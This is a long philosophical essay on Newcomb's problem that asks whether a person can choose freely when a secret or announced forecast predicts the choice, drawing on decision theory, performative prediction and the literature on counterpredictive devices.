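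People can deliberate about something they already know they will do. In Kapitan's example, Mr Hawkins decides at 10 am to take his son bowling at 3 pm. At 2:44 he has momentarily forgotten this and wonders whether to play golf. Chevarie-Cossette describes a beginner at chess who knows he will castle, because someone has told him to, but wants to understand why it is a good move before deciding. However, people can't deliberate about a question while treating its answer as settled. A secret forecast gives the chooser no answer to treat as settled, so the question stays open.

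Not knowing is also not enough to give a person a choice. Someone who boards a train without realising it is non-stop can deliberate rationally about whether to get off at the next station. Her beliefs meet Pereboom's conditions, but one of those beliefs is false, because the train won't stop. For Ruth to have a choice, it must be *true* that she will take whichever boxes she decides to take.

### What "could" means before the answer is in

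If Ruth can take only one of her options, it seems wrong for her to think that she could take either. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains this "could" by how planning works. A simple planning program starts from the present situation and labels as "reachable" the situations it can get to by some series of actions. A person planning a drive from San Jose does something similar. She knows the way to San Francisco and from there to Berkeley, so she counts Berkeley as a place she could go, whether or not she ever goes. In Yudkowsky's account, "I could" expresses this label, meaning that an action would lead there *if she wanted to take it*.

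The computer scientist Gary Drescher argued similarly in *Good and Real* (2006) that a mechanical process can count as making a choice if it selects an action by comparing what would follow from the alternatives.

Here is a program that compares two options:

```
choose():
    chocolate = score("chocolate")    (gives 8)
    vanilla   = score("vanilla")      (gives 5)
    return the option with the higher score
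```

Suppose a program chooses between chocolate and vanilla by comparing their scores. Someone runs a copy of it an hour earlier, with the same scores, and seals the result in an envelope. The copy returns chocolate, so the original is certain to return chocolate too. The original still has to compute a score for vanilla, because it arrives at chocolate by comparing the two. Rewriting the program to return chocolate automatically wouldn't avoid the comparison, since someone would first have to compare the options to find out that chocolate is the answer.

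In this sense both flavours are reachable until the last line runs, because the program would return either one if that flavour had the higher score. Yudkowsky gives the example of a man at the edge of a cliff who doesn't want to die. He could step off, in the sense that his legs would carry him over if he chose to. It may still be physically impossible that he will, because his brain is such that he won't choose to. Yudkowsky warns that "could" can also express probability, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that the speaker could have one whenever they wanted.

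*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) argues that anyone who decides by a fixed procedure must imagine results that the procedure can't produce. Only one option is possible, but the person doesn't know which one until the procedure has finished. In an online discussion, a programmer took this further by designing a program that has a full copy of its own code. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if I return 1, the payoff is $1,000,000", then returns the number with the highest proven payoff. It still has to go through the options, even though nothing about it is hidden or random. One commenter pointed out that the proofs show what happens when the program returns the number it actually returns, but don't clearly show what *would* have happened if it had returned another.

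The two copies are also useful for testing the idea that the prediction depends on the choice.

| What changes | Sealed prediction | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Vanilla's score is 9 in both copies | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Someone swaps the note in the envelope | Vanilla | Chocolate |

As with the machine that scans Ruth's brain, the choice and the prediction both come from the same earlier facts, here the scores and the rule, so the choice doesn't cause the prediction. Still, anything that would have changed the choice would also have changed an accurate prediction. The prediction doesn't help cause the choice either, as the swapped note shows.

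It is doubtful that a few lines of code that return a flavour really choose anything, since the program has no desires. An incompatibilist can also accept the whole account as a description of how people *think* about their options, and still say that a free person needs options that are actually open. So the account answers the worry that deliberating is confused when only one result is possible, but it doesn't settle whether freedom requires real alternatives.

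### A bet about which side of the bed

An online essay from November 2025 argues that nobody is choosing freely in Newcomb's problem. On the writer's view, a successful prediction doesn't always take away freedom. If I predict that you will get out of bed tomorrow, and you do, you may still have chosen to, because you weren't trying to prove me wrong. But suppose I bet you $100,000 that I can predict, a day ahead, which side of the bed you will get out of, and be right more than 75% of the time for a month. If I win, the writer says, you were not freely choosing your side, because you had a very strong incentive to surprise me and couldn't.

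I would be unlikely to win by luck, because I would need at least 23 correct predictions over 30 days, and guessing has about a one in 380 chance of achieving that. The writer generalizes from this case that if something can predict your act better than chance however hard you try to prevent it, you don't have free will over that act. Asking what you should choose in front of such a predictor is like asking what a circuit should output once somebody has wired it.

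The principle is attractive because it resembles an everyday test. If a heavy drinker can't stay sober for a day even for $100,000, we conclude that he can't help drinking. The principle also explains why a perfect predictor seems different from a mother who guesses well, since Ben could surprise his mother if he wanted to but couldn't surprise a perfect predictor. The writer makes the same point with an algorithm that observes people for years and then sorts them into cooperators and defectors. A free person could behave like a cooperator until the last minute and then defect, so if nobody can fool the algorithm, the people it sorts must not be free to change.

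A commenter replied by comparing a decision to a sum. If someone enters 71 + 12 into a calculator, it shows 83. Other calculators will show 83 too, without any contact between them, and a person who is good at arithmetic can say "83" before anyone presses a key. The sum determines the answer, not the person or the other calculators. In the same way, a predictor who knows what you will decide has found out the result of your thinking, but your thinking still determines what you decide.

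The essay's writer answered that it would be meaningless to discuss whether the calculator *should* show 83 or 84. This is a fair objection to the comparison, because addition doesn't involve considering 84 and rejecting it. The commenter replied that a person's thinking does involve comparing options, and still would if the person were running as a program in a data centre. The writer was not persuaded, and held that decision theory is about people who could take another option right up to the moment of decision. In the writer's view, saying that a procedure determines the result gives up on choice in that sense.

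The calculator reply refutes the idea that the *predictor* settles what you do. It doesn't show that you could have done anything else, but the commenter didn't think choosing requires that ability.

The bet is weaker evidence than it seems, because it tests whether you can be unpredictable. The drinker tries to stay sober and fails, but someone who loses the bet may be perfectly able to get out on the left whenever she decides to. If I offered her $100,000 to use the left side every day for a month, she would collect it easily. She loses the bet because I can foresee the sequence she produces. She could probably prevent that by tossing a coin each morning and following the result, but then the coin toss would determine which side she used, and it is hard to see why that would make each morning's choice more her own. Yudkowsky also says that a person who decided at random "could scarcely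 be said to be in 'control'".

### Only undetermined choices

Libertarians about free will would say these conditions leave out what matters. In *The Powers of Rational Beings*, van Inwagen describes time as a "garden of forking paths", in which someone making a decision faces several possible futures. If determinism is true, the path never forks. Ben may like chocolate, think about it and not know what he will say, but on this view only one answer is open to him. According to Kapitan, Richard Taylor thought that a person can't regard an act as up to him if he supposes that conditions beyond his control will settle his choice.

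Betty's case supports this view somewhat. She satisfies most of the conditions, yet people are reluctant to call her free. If the reason is that something outside her control determined her decision, the same reason applies to everyone in a determined world. A libertarian can also say that people who sense they have no choice are making a sound inference, because a predictor that never fails and works by calculation would be evidence that the choice was determined. On this view, only a predictor that sees the future could be infallible about a free person.

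It is hard to say what the absence of a determining cause adds to a choice. Suppose that with the same tastes, thoughts and past, Ben might have asked for either chocolate or vanilla. Then nothing about him explains why he chose chocolate rather than vanilla. Libertarians can answer that he had reasons for both and would have acted on his own reasons either way. But those reasons would make either choice understandable without explaining why he chose one over the other, and many philosophers think this looks like luck.

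Jenann Ismael, whose work Evans summarises, thinks the libertarian worry depends on a mistaken picture of determinism. People imagine the past and the laws pushing them because they know causes mainly from pushing and pulling things. In her view, the laws of nature are patterns to which human actions contribute, not "iron rails". This removes the suggestion of force, but it doesn't by itself give Ben a second option, so a libertarian who cares about alternatives rather than pushing need not concede.

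### Predicted, manipulated, coerced and fated

Fate is the clearest case of having no choice. Yudkowsky imagines an author who writes a novel and has living people act it out, with hidden machinery that forces events back to the script whenever someone departs from it. The outcome would then be the same whatever people decided. A predictor has no such machinery. Even in the scripted world, though, a person who happened to follow the script unprompted would be in the same position as Jones, and would have made the decision alone.

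The table compares four people: Ruth, whose choice a machine has calculated and kept secret; Betty; a man who gives a robber his wallet at knifepoint; and a passenger who tries to get off a non-stop train. A person can choose without being free in the ordinary sense. The robber's victim, for example, decides what to do, but the robber has made every other option terrible. The last row gives the libertarian's condition, the only one that Ruth may fail.

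| | Predicted (Ruth) | Manipulated (Betty) | Coerced (robber's victim) | Fated (train passenger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for own reasons | Yes | Yes, but scientists alter their strength | Yes, but the robber supplies the main one | No, she stays on despite her reasons |
| Deliberation produces what happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't know the outcome before deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she thinks the train will stop |
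| Would do otherwise for a good enough reason | Yes | Doubtful, as the scientists have picked a button | Yes, if it was worth the risk | No |
| No one else's forecast or plan helps cause the outcome | Yes | No, the scientists' plan does | No, the robber's threat does | No, the train's schedule does |
| Could do otherwise with exactly the same past | Not if the facts the machine used determine her choice | No | Only if his choice is undetermined | No |

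## What happens if the person is told the prediction?

No infallible predictor could announce its forecast to a person who is able and determined to do the opposite. Suppose the machine now tells Ruth, "You will take only the closed box," and out of spite she reaches for the open one as well. If the machine is infallible, it seems something must stop her. People who feel powerless in front of a perfect predictor may be imagining a scene like this, in which they try to escape a forecast and fail, though no experiment seems to have tested this explanation. Newcomb's predictor, however, keeps its forecast secret.

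### Four ways to respond to a forecast

Let 0 stand for taking only the closed box and 1 for taking both. The predictor announces 0 or 1 to Ruth before she acts. Let *f*(*x*) be what she does after hearing *x*. She could follow any of four rules, since there are two possible announcements and two possible acts.

| Ruth's rule | After hearing 0 | After hearing 1 | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
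| Always take one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Comply | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | None |

An announcement comes true if *f*(*x*) = *x*. Mathematicians call such an *x* a fixed point, and three of the four rules have at least one.

If Ruth always takes one box, the predictor can tell her so without making the prediction false. She will do what she was going to do anyway, like Ben when his mother says that he will want chocolate. If she instead does whatever the predictor says she will do, either prediction will come true, so the predictor decides which boxes she takes by deciding what to say. It then influences her, but only because she goes along with it.

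Only the contrary rule prevents the predictor from announcing a true prediction, even when the predictor knows Ruth's rule perfectly. If it tells her "one box", she will take both, and it can correctly write "both boxes" on a note that she never sees. Garrett and Joaquin (2021) give an everyday version in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*. Nobody can correctly tell you that you will have eggs tomorrow if hearing this will make you choose not to have them.

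If Ruth hears the forecast, tries to defy it and fails, something else must therefore have stopped her. Her hand might slip, or somebody might hold the second box down. She would then be like the passenger on the non-stop train. But the predictor can't interfere with Ruth, so this scene adds a constraint that isn't in Newcomb's problem.

Contrary rules exist whenever a person has at least two options, as the online post *Fixed points and free will* points out. With three options there are 27 possible rules, and under 8 of them, no announcement comes true.

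### Public forecasts that come true

Economists have studied the same problem because a published forecast can change what people do. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, asked whether a forecaster could allow for this effect and still be right. They found that a correct public forecast exists if the response to it varies continuously, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result.

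*Performative Prediction* (2023) reproduces Simon's argument, which a drawing can show. The forecast, from 0% to 100%, runs along the bottom of a square, and the actual result runs up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line showing how people respond to each forecast must start on or above the diagonal, because no result is below 0%, and end on or below it, because no result is above 100%. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

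Suppose a candidate would get 70% of the vote if the forecast were 0%, and loses a quarter of a percentage point for each point the forecast rises. If the forecast is *x*, the result is 70 − 0.25*x*. The forecast matches the result when 1.25*x* = 70, so the pollster should announce 56%, which will come true even though voters react against it.

The philosopher Michael Scriven objected in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that voters' responses may well jump at 50%, where the forecast starts to favour the other candidate. For example, a candidate might get 55% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or lower, and 45% if it is higher, because some supporters want to help only an underdog. Every possible forecast is then wrong. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow made the more general objection that Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which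 Simon relied on, requires continuity and so doesn't apply to discrete choices.

Ruth's choice between one box and two is discrete, but the predictor could announce a probability instead. Scriven thought a contrary person could defeat this too, by doing something (100 − *r*)% of the time when the forecast is *r*%. But this fails when *r* is 50, because the forecast is then correct. To defeat every such forecast, she needs a rule with a jump, such as always taking both boxes if the announced chance of doing so is 50% or less, and never taking both if it is higher.

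*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always predict social events accurately in a statistical sense, however their predictions influence people. Roughly, this means that events forecast at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. But the paper also shows that forecasts can meet this standard and still have the largest possible expected error. If a contrary person is told there is a 50% chance she will take both boxes, the forecast may be accurate in this sense, but it doesn't show which boxes she will take.

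A forecaster may also have a reason not to announce the forecast that would come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves this for every scoring method in a standard class that normally rewards honesty. Suppose the chance that Ruth takes both boxes is 50% if the predictor announces 50%, and moves with the announcement by 0.8 percentage points for each point. Then 50% is the only announcement that matches the resulting chance. A common scoring method sets the penalty as the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Announcing 50% always gives a penalty of 0.25. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 90%, so the penalty is 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.10. Because Ruth hears the forecast, the predictor can score better by pushing her towards both boxes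 than by announcing the one forecast that would be right.

### A box that does the opposite

Determinism doesn't rule out a device that does the opposite of whatever it is predicted to do, since an ordinary deterministic computer program could do this when given the prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes such a counterpredictive device, a box with a red light and a green one. It flashes red if someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, and green if they enter red. Ismael uses the device to answer the objection that if determinism is true, nobody can follow the contrary rule against a predictor that knows everything.

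Ismael then supposes that the same world contains what she calls a natural oracle, a person or machine that is part of the universe and can predict its whole future from its past. If the oracle has to enter its forecast into the box, the forecast should be both right, because the oracle makes no mistakes, and wrong, because the box works. Since the box is clearly possible, she concludes that determinism does not guarantee that an oracle is possible.

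The first part of her explanation is that a predictor inside the universe can't have all the facts it needs. Suppose it predicts at 11:00 what the box will do at 11:01. According to relativity, no influence travels faster than light. By 11:01, influences can have reached the box from about 18 million kilometres further away than at 11:00, and one of them might disturb it. George Fredericks made a similar point about light signals in Gardner's column, but presented it as a practical obstacle. Ismael argues that there is no objective sense in which these distant events have already happened when the predictor makes its forecast.

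The other part is interference, because the forecast affects what the box does. The predictor would first have to work out what it was going to predict, and any answer would be a reason to change the forecast. This explains why the forecast fails every time better than ignorance of distant events does. Those events will hardly ever disturb a box on a table, so not knowing about them can explain only an occasional mistake.

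In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that ignorance is not enough even to explain why there can't be an oracle. A predictor that can't *know* the complete state of the universe might still guess it correctly. If it then calculates without error, its forecast ought to be right, yet the box will still prove it wrong. Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael defended in 2016, which relies on the view that laws of nature are summaries of everything that ever happens. The failed forecast is one of the events that the laws summarise, so a predictor that guessed the state correctly and calculated without error must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst thinks this solution works only if future events do not exist yet.

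Garrett and Joaquin think that none of this is necessary. They hold that an oracle and the box can each exist, but that it is incoherent to suppose the oracle gives the box a correct forecast and the box then defies it. Dorst accepts that the combination is logically impossible but still wants to know why, as mathematicians may look for a more illuminating proof of something they have already proved. The dispute matters for the theory of laws but makes little difference to Ruth. They all agree that no predictor can give a correct forecast to a device or person that then does the opposite.

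A predictor outside the universe avoids the problem because nobody can enter its forecast into the box. It could foresee both the announcement and the defiance. An ordinary onlooker who knows how the box works and hears what someone enters could do the same.

### Can you defy a forecast you haven't heard?

Scriven had argued, more boldly than Ismael, that some people would be unpredictable even to someone who kept the forecast secret. Suppose Ruth wants above all to avoid being predictable, has all the predictor's information and can do the same calculations. If the information implies that she will take one box, she can work this out and take both. So the information either implies something false or doesn't imply any particular choice. Scriven distinguished this from hiding a forecast: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not."

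In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that Ruth and the predictor can both finish their calculations. To predict Ruth, the predictor has to work through her calculations, which include her attempt to reproduce the predictor's own, so how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, Ruth can't find out the forecast, and it may well be right. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess.

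Lewis and Richardson concluded that for any predictor there could be a person it fails to predict, and for any such person there could be another predictor that succeeds. This falls short of what Scriven needed, which was a single person no predictor could predict. Lewis and Richardson's reply works well for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor usually has far more computing power than the player. But it doesn't help a predictor that has to announce its forecast. As Ismael points out, extra speed is then useless, because Ruth only needs to hear the forecast and do the opposite.

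Scriven also described a way to show that he could defy forecasts. Somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. He reasoned that each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said, so after ten rounds there is only one chance in 1,024 that none of them matched. But a psychologist who knew everything about Scriven would have known that either announcement would fail, so there was no correct one to match. The experiment shows only that he was following a rule of doing the opposite of what was announced.

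Donald MacKay, who began publishing on the subject in 1960, asked whether Ruth ought to believe a forecast of her own choice. If an observer works out from the state of her brain that she will take one box, believing the forecast would change her brain, and the forecast might no longer hold. The observer could look for a forecast that would be correct if she believed it. But if it would be correct only because she believed it, she would make no mistake in rejecting it. MacKay's argument is persuasive for forecasts of this kind, but weaker for those that will come true whether or not she believes them, such as a forecast that she will take a $10 note instead of a $5 note.

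### Does defiance show that you are free?

In *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016), Ismael asks readers to adopt a policy of doing the opposite of whatever a supposedly all-knowing predictor says they will do. Most people think nothing would stop them from doing this. She argues that determinism is compatible with this freedom, and in her 2019 paper she says this freedom has a good claim to be the sense in which people are free. She also reports that Richard Holton uses the puzzle against the argument that determinism should make people resigned to their fate. A smoker who dreads hearing that she will smoke tonight can reassure herself that she could prove the speaker wrong.

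But the box with two lights can also defy forecasts, and nobody thinks it has free will. Once someone had entered "green", it had no alternative but to flash red, and it would have flashed green only if someone had entered something else. Ruth's defiance likewise shows that she responds to what people tell her, but it doesn't show that she could do otherwise with exactly the same past. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also argues that the puzzle gives compatibilism no support.

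The ability to defy a forecast is still relevant to the complaint "My deciding makes no difference". If someone hears a prediction that she will take one box, decides to take both and then does so, she has good evidence that her decisions affect what she does.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

A predictor can reveal its forecast without speaking. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the player can see whether the second one holds $1 million. The money is there only if the predictor expected her to take that box alone, so seeing it is like being told "one box". The same four rules apply to this version.

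| Ruth's rule | If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | What she can win from a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | Takes one | Takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Takes both | Takes both | $1,000 |
| Comply | Takes one | Takes both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Takes both | Takes one | No consistent result |

A perfect predictor can't play this game with someone who sees the prediction and does the opposite. The blog post *How Not to Solve Newcomb's Paradox* describes such a case from the predictor's side. A player who hates AI has installed spyware that will show him the AI predictor's forecast, and he plans to defy it. The predictor knows his plan, but either forecast would be wrong. If it forecasts two boxes, he will take one and leave with nothing, and if it forecasts one, he will take both and leave with $1,001,000.

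*On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a decision theorist, argues that if Ruth sees the million, she should take both boxes, because doing so is certain to get her $1,000 more. The post criticises functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Under their theory, Ruth should consider what would follow if the theory recommended one act or the other to everyone who faces her problem. If it recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty, so she should take only that box. The post objects that this reasoning is irrelevant to someone who can already see the money.

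The objection is strong if the predictor is very good but not perfect. A few people will see the $1 million, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. A perfect predictor never shows the million to anyone who would take both boxes on seeing it, so nobody can leave with the extra $1,000 as well.

Seeing the million does not trap Ruth either. She can reach the second box, and nothing is stopping her from taking it. If she were going to take both boxes, she would have seen an empty box instead of the million. If she sees the million and takes both anyway, she has shown that the predictor is fallible, whatever she was told about its record.

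### A cookie or a bonk on the head

An online exchange about decision theory contains a simpler case. You can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. Which do you choose?

Most people would take the cookie, which makes part of the description false. The writer who proposed the case thinks the problem is incomplete because it doesn't specify what happens if you refute the description. You should try to take the cookie if refuting it earns you two cookies, but accept the bonk if refuting it means you die in a desert. The writer applies the same reasoning to decisions in which a perfect predictor has already acted on its forecast. When an act would contradict what you have been told, you need to know what would have happened to you instead. Under the rules of the transparent boxes case, you would have found the second box empty.

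This is a reasonable way to complete a puzzle, but a person in a real room would hear the prediction that she will choose the bonk as somebody's claim. Even if the speaker called it certain, she could take the cookie and conclude that the speaker was wrong. If she always prefers cookies, a perfect predictor would never have told her she would choose the bonk.

### Predicting yourself while you decide

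Ruth might also try to predict her own choice. In a review of Syrakos's paper, Ehtibar Dzhafarov imagines an all-knowing demon that tries to predict whether it will move in an hour. The demon knows it can act against any prediction it makes, so it falls into what he calls "predictive paralysis". It is applying the contrary rule to its own predictions.

People who are making a decision usually do what they conclude they will do. If Ruth concludes "I'll take one box", she takes one, and if she concludes "I'll take both", she takes both, so either conclusion would be true. Ismael therefore treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, and compares it to a machine that has to predict the answer it is about to display. Whatever it displays will be correct, so the facts don't restrict its answer, and it can give the one whose effects it prefers.

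Some decision theorists think that people can't make even uncertain predictions about what they will choose while they are still deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not assign probabilities to the acts a person is choosing between. Isaac Levi expressed a similar view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Spohn and Levi concluded that it makes no sense to assign Ruth a probability for her own choice, and one of their arguments is about betting. If she is 70% confident that it will rain, she should be willing to pay up to $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it does. A bet that pays $10 if she takes only the closed box is different, because she decides whether she wins. If she was indifferent between her options, she could pay $9 for the bet, take one box and be sure of a dollar's profit. If she was set on taking both boxes, she might pay nothing.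 Either way, the price she pays doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to take one box.

James Joyce replied in 2002 that this relies on a flawed view of how to measure belief. The bet gives Ruth a new reason to take one box, so it changes what it was supposed to measure. She can still have a belief about what she will do, just as water still has a temperature when the thermometer heats it. Joyce also argued that people need beliefs about their own decisions to decide deliberately, and that these beliefs can be self-fulfilling, much as Ismael describes.

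Spohn and Levi also argued that such probabilities would be useless for choosing. It would be odd for Ruth to count "I'll probably take one box" as a reason to take one box. Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in 2002 and concluded that people can predict their own choice while still deliberating about it. A probability that is useless for choosing can still be useful for something else. Someone who is still deciding whether to go to a party may think it 80% likely that she will go, and arrange a babysitter because of it.

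Levi also worried that if Ruth is certain she will choose rationally and knows which option is best, she can be certain she won't take the other, which then no longer seems to be an option. But being sure you won't do something is different from being unable to do it, as with the $5 note. Alan Hájek rejected the whole thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). His side has the better case, because the opposing view has strange consequences. For example, a diner who thinks she will probably order her usual dish would have to lose that opinion when she opened the menu and recover it when she closed it.

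The dispute also affects Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is perfect, the million is in the closed box exactly when Ruth will take one box, so the two must be equally probable for her. If she can't have a probability for her own choice, she can't have one for the million either. Levi thought this was a problem for causal decision theory. Joyce answered that the theory doesn't require people to predict their own acts, and in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes whatever the probability of the million.

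A forecast that she will *probably* take one box therefore gives Ruth no reason to stop deliberating. She can treat it like her own guess about what she will do. Even if she fully trusts a forecast, she can still think about whether the choice is a good one, just as the chess beginner who knows he will castle can still consider whether he should.

### What keeping the forecast secret protects

A perfect predictor doesn't have to hide its predictions from everyone. It could tell Ben that he will choose chocolate, or a committed two-boxer that she will take both boxes. With a contrary person, it can be perfect only if she doesn't learn the prediction before she acts. Scriven drew the same conclusion about God, who could know what such people will do only by keeping the prediction from them or by taking away their ability to want to defy him. Abraham's prophet could therefore pass on God's knowledge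 to some people but not to others.

Saying nothing may not be enough, because a contrary person might see into the box or work out the forecast for herself.

Keeping the forecast secret leaves Ruth's options open as far as she knows, so she still has to decide what to do. It also prevents the forecast from influencing her, as an announced forecast might even if it came true. But secrecy can't give her an alternative that she would otherwise lack. If the facts about Monday settle what she will do on Tuesday, they also settle whether she will overhear a forecast and defy it.

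## Is there still a question of what to do when the predictor cannot be wrong?

Suppose Ruth knows the forecast is certain to be right, but it stays secret, so she can't defy it. She still has to take one box or two. Some philosophers think there is nothing left to decide, or that the puzzle contradicts itself. Others think Ruth has a real decision to make, but they disagree about the answer, as they do when the predictor is merely very good. One way to see what perfection adds to the dispute is to raise the predictor's accuracy gradually to 100%.

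### Two results that stop happening

Imagine that a million people play Newcomb's game, and that half of them take only the closed box. These are the numbers who leave with each amount:

| Accuracy | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, nothing | Both boxes, $1,001,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 495,000 |
| 99.9% | 499,500 | 500 | 500 | 499,500 |
| 99.999% | 499,995 | 5 | 5 | 499,995 |
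| 100% | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |

Evidential and causal decision theory each give the same answer at 100% accuracy as at 99%. For an evidential decision theorist, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000 at 99% accuracy, and they are worth $1,000,000 and $1,000 at 100%. For a causal decision theorist, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing at every level of accuracy, including 100%.

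If two of the results can't occur, we could cross them out. That would leave $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and the choice would look easy. The dominance argument would then fail, because each of its comparisons uses one of the deleted results. It compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing, and $1,000 with nothing if the predictor forecast two-boxing.

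Two-boxers reply that they never expected the results that a perfect predictor rules out. They use those results to say what *would* happen if the player acted differently. Someone who is certain not to touch a hot stove still has a good reason not to touch it, because she would burn her hand if she did, even though there is no chance of that happening. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave the standard defence of two-boxing in 1978, held that a perfect predictor makes no difference to their argument, as Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) point out in *The philosopher's paradox*.

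The stove differs, though, because nothing about it prevents a person from touching it and getting burnt, whereas a perfect predictor rules out taking both boxes and finding the million. When Ruth imagines making the choice she won't in fact make, she has to suppose either that the predictor would have been wrong or that the closed box would have had different contents. Two-boxers suppose the predictor would have been wrong. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) traces this to the assumption that a free decision is independent of anything not in its future, so the contents of the box would have been the same whichever option Ruth took. One-boxers suppose instead that the contents would have been different. A forum post, *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, suggests that both sides are consistent and differ over what accepting the premises commits them to.

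The two-boxer's position depends on what "perfect" means. If the predictor is certain never to make a mistake but could have made one, for example because it is a machine that can malfunction, the results in which it errs are still possible, and there is no good reason to exclude them. If the predictor could not possibly be wrong, as might be true of God, the closed box is empty in every possible situation in which Ruth takes both. "If she took both, she would get $1,001,000" is then false, unless we allow reasoning about impossible situations.

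In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed considers a predictor who is infallible in the weaker sense of being "certainly actually correct". He argues that it is irrational to treat this predictor differently from a nearly perfect one, and that the temptation to do so is a well-documented cognitive illusion. It resembles the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to removing the last small chance of a bad result. Ahmed is right about the weaker sense. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 99.999% to 100% changes the evidential value of each option by only $10, so a person who takes both boxes at 99.999% needs some other reason to switch at 100%. A predictor that *couldn't* be wrong would give them one, but the weaker sense only requires that the predictor is never in fact wrong.

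### Does the problem contradict itself?

Aaronson divides people into one-boxers, two-boxers and "Wittgensteins", named after the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that many philosophical problems are confusions. Wittgensteins say that if the predictor existed, you would have no free will and so would not be making a choice. They conclude that since you are making one, the predictor can't exist. Aaronson used to agree with them. But their argument assumes that nobody can choose what someone else has infallibly predicted, and Ruth meets every condition for choosing except perhaps the one set by libertarians about free will.

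The philosopher John Pollock drew a similar conclusion about a predictor who relies on a property that completely determines what people do. He thought that their choices may seem voluntary but aren't. Neal replies that if this were so, the choices would be involuntary whether or not a predictor used the property.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, took the problem seriously for decades. In 2004 he decided that it was not a genuine decision problem at all, and compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase "on which an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started". Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, tries to find the exact point where the staircase goes wrong. His reconstruction has three steps:

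1. I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
2. The demon predicts whatever I choose.
3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

Slezak compares this to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." The steps do lead to a contradiction, but the first step is the contrary rule, which a player can follow only if she learns the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is secret.

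Slezak also proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes would pick up the readiness potential, and a computer would fill or empty the closed box about 400 milliseconds before the player was conscious of deciding. He thinks this would give the player exactly the same choice problem. If so, the problem can't be incoherent, which conflicts with his view that the story is impossible. But the readiness potential doesn't reveal which box a person will take, and Neal objects that less than half a second leaves no time to deliberate.

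In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson argue that the problem is ill-formed because its set-up generates a regress. The predictor forecasts what you will do in a situation that itself includes a forecast of what you will do in it, and so on. This does not seem to make the problem unintelligible. A programmer can read a four-line program that always takes one box, write down "one box" and fill the boxes accordingly. The program then plays a game that includes a forecast of how it will play, and we can understand what happened without spelling out an endless description.

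*Against Newcomb*, a blog post by thiagovscoelho (2025), argues more modestly that anyone who believes they are facing a true Newcomb problem has fallen for an illusion or reasoned badly, and should change their beliefs until they no longer think so. This would be sensible advice in real life. According to Slezak, the philosopher McKay suggested in 2004 that a long enough run of correct predictions might convince you that somebody was cheating. If the cheat fills the box after you choose, taking one box causes the million to be there, so causal decision theorists would take one box too. But doubting that anyone will ever face a perfect predictor doesn't show that someone who did would have nothing to decide.

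### Two games in one story

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the story is consistent only after someone fills in a missing detail. They describe two players, Fearful and Realist, who disagree about what each side controls.

Fearful thinks that the predictor controls how well its forecast matches the choice, and that the player controls only how likely she is to take each option. If the match is perfect, Fearful should take one box. Realist thinks that the predictor controls only how likely it is to make each forecast, and that the player can choose independently of the forecast, so Realist should take both boxes.

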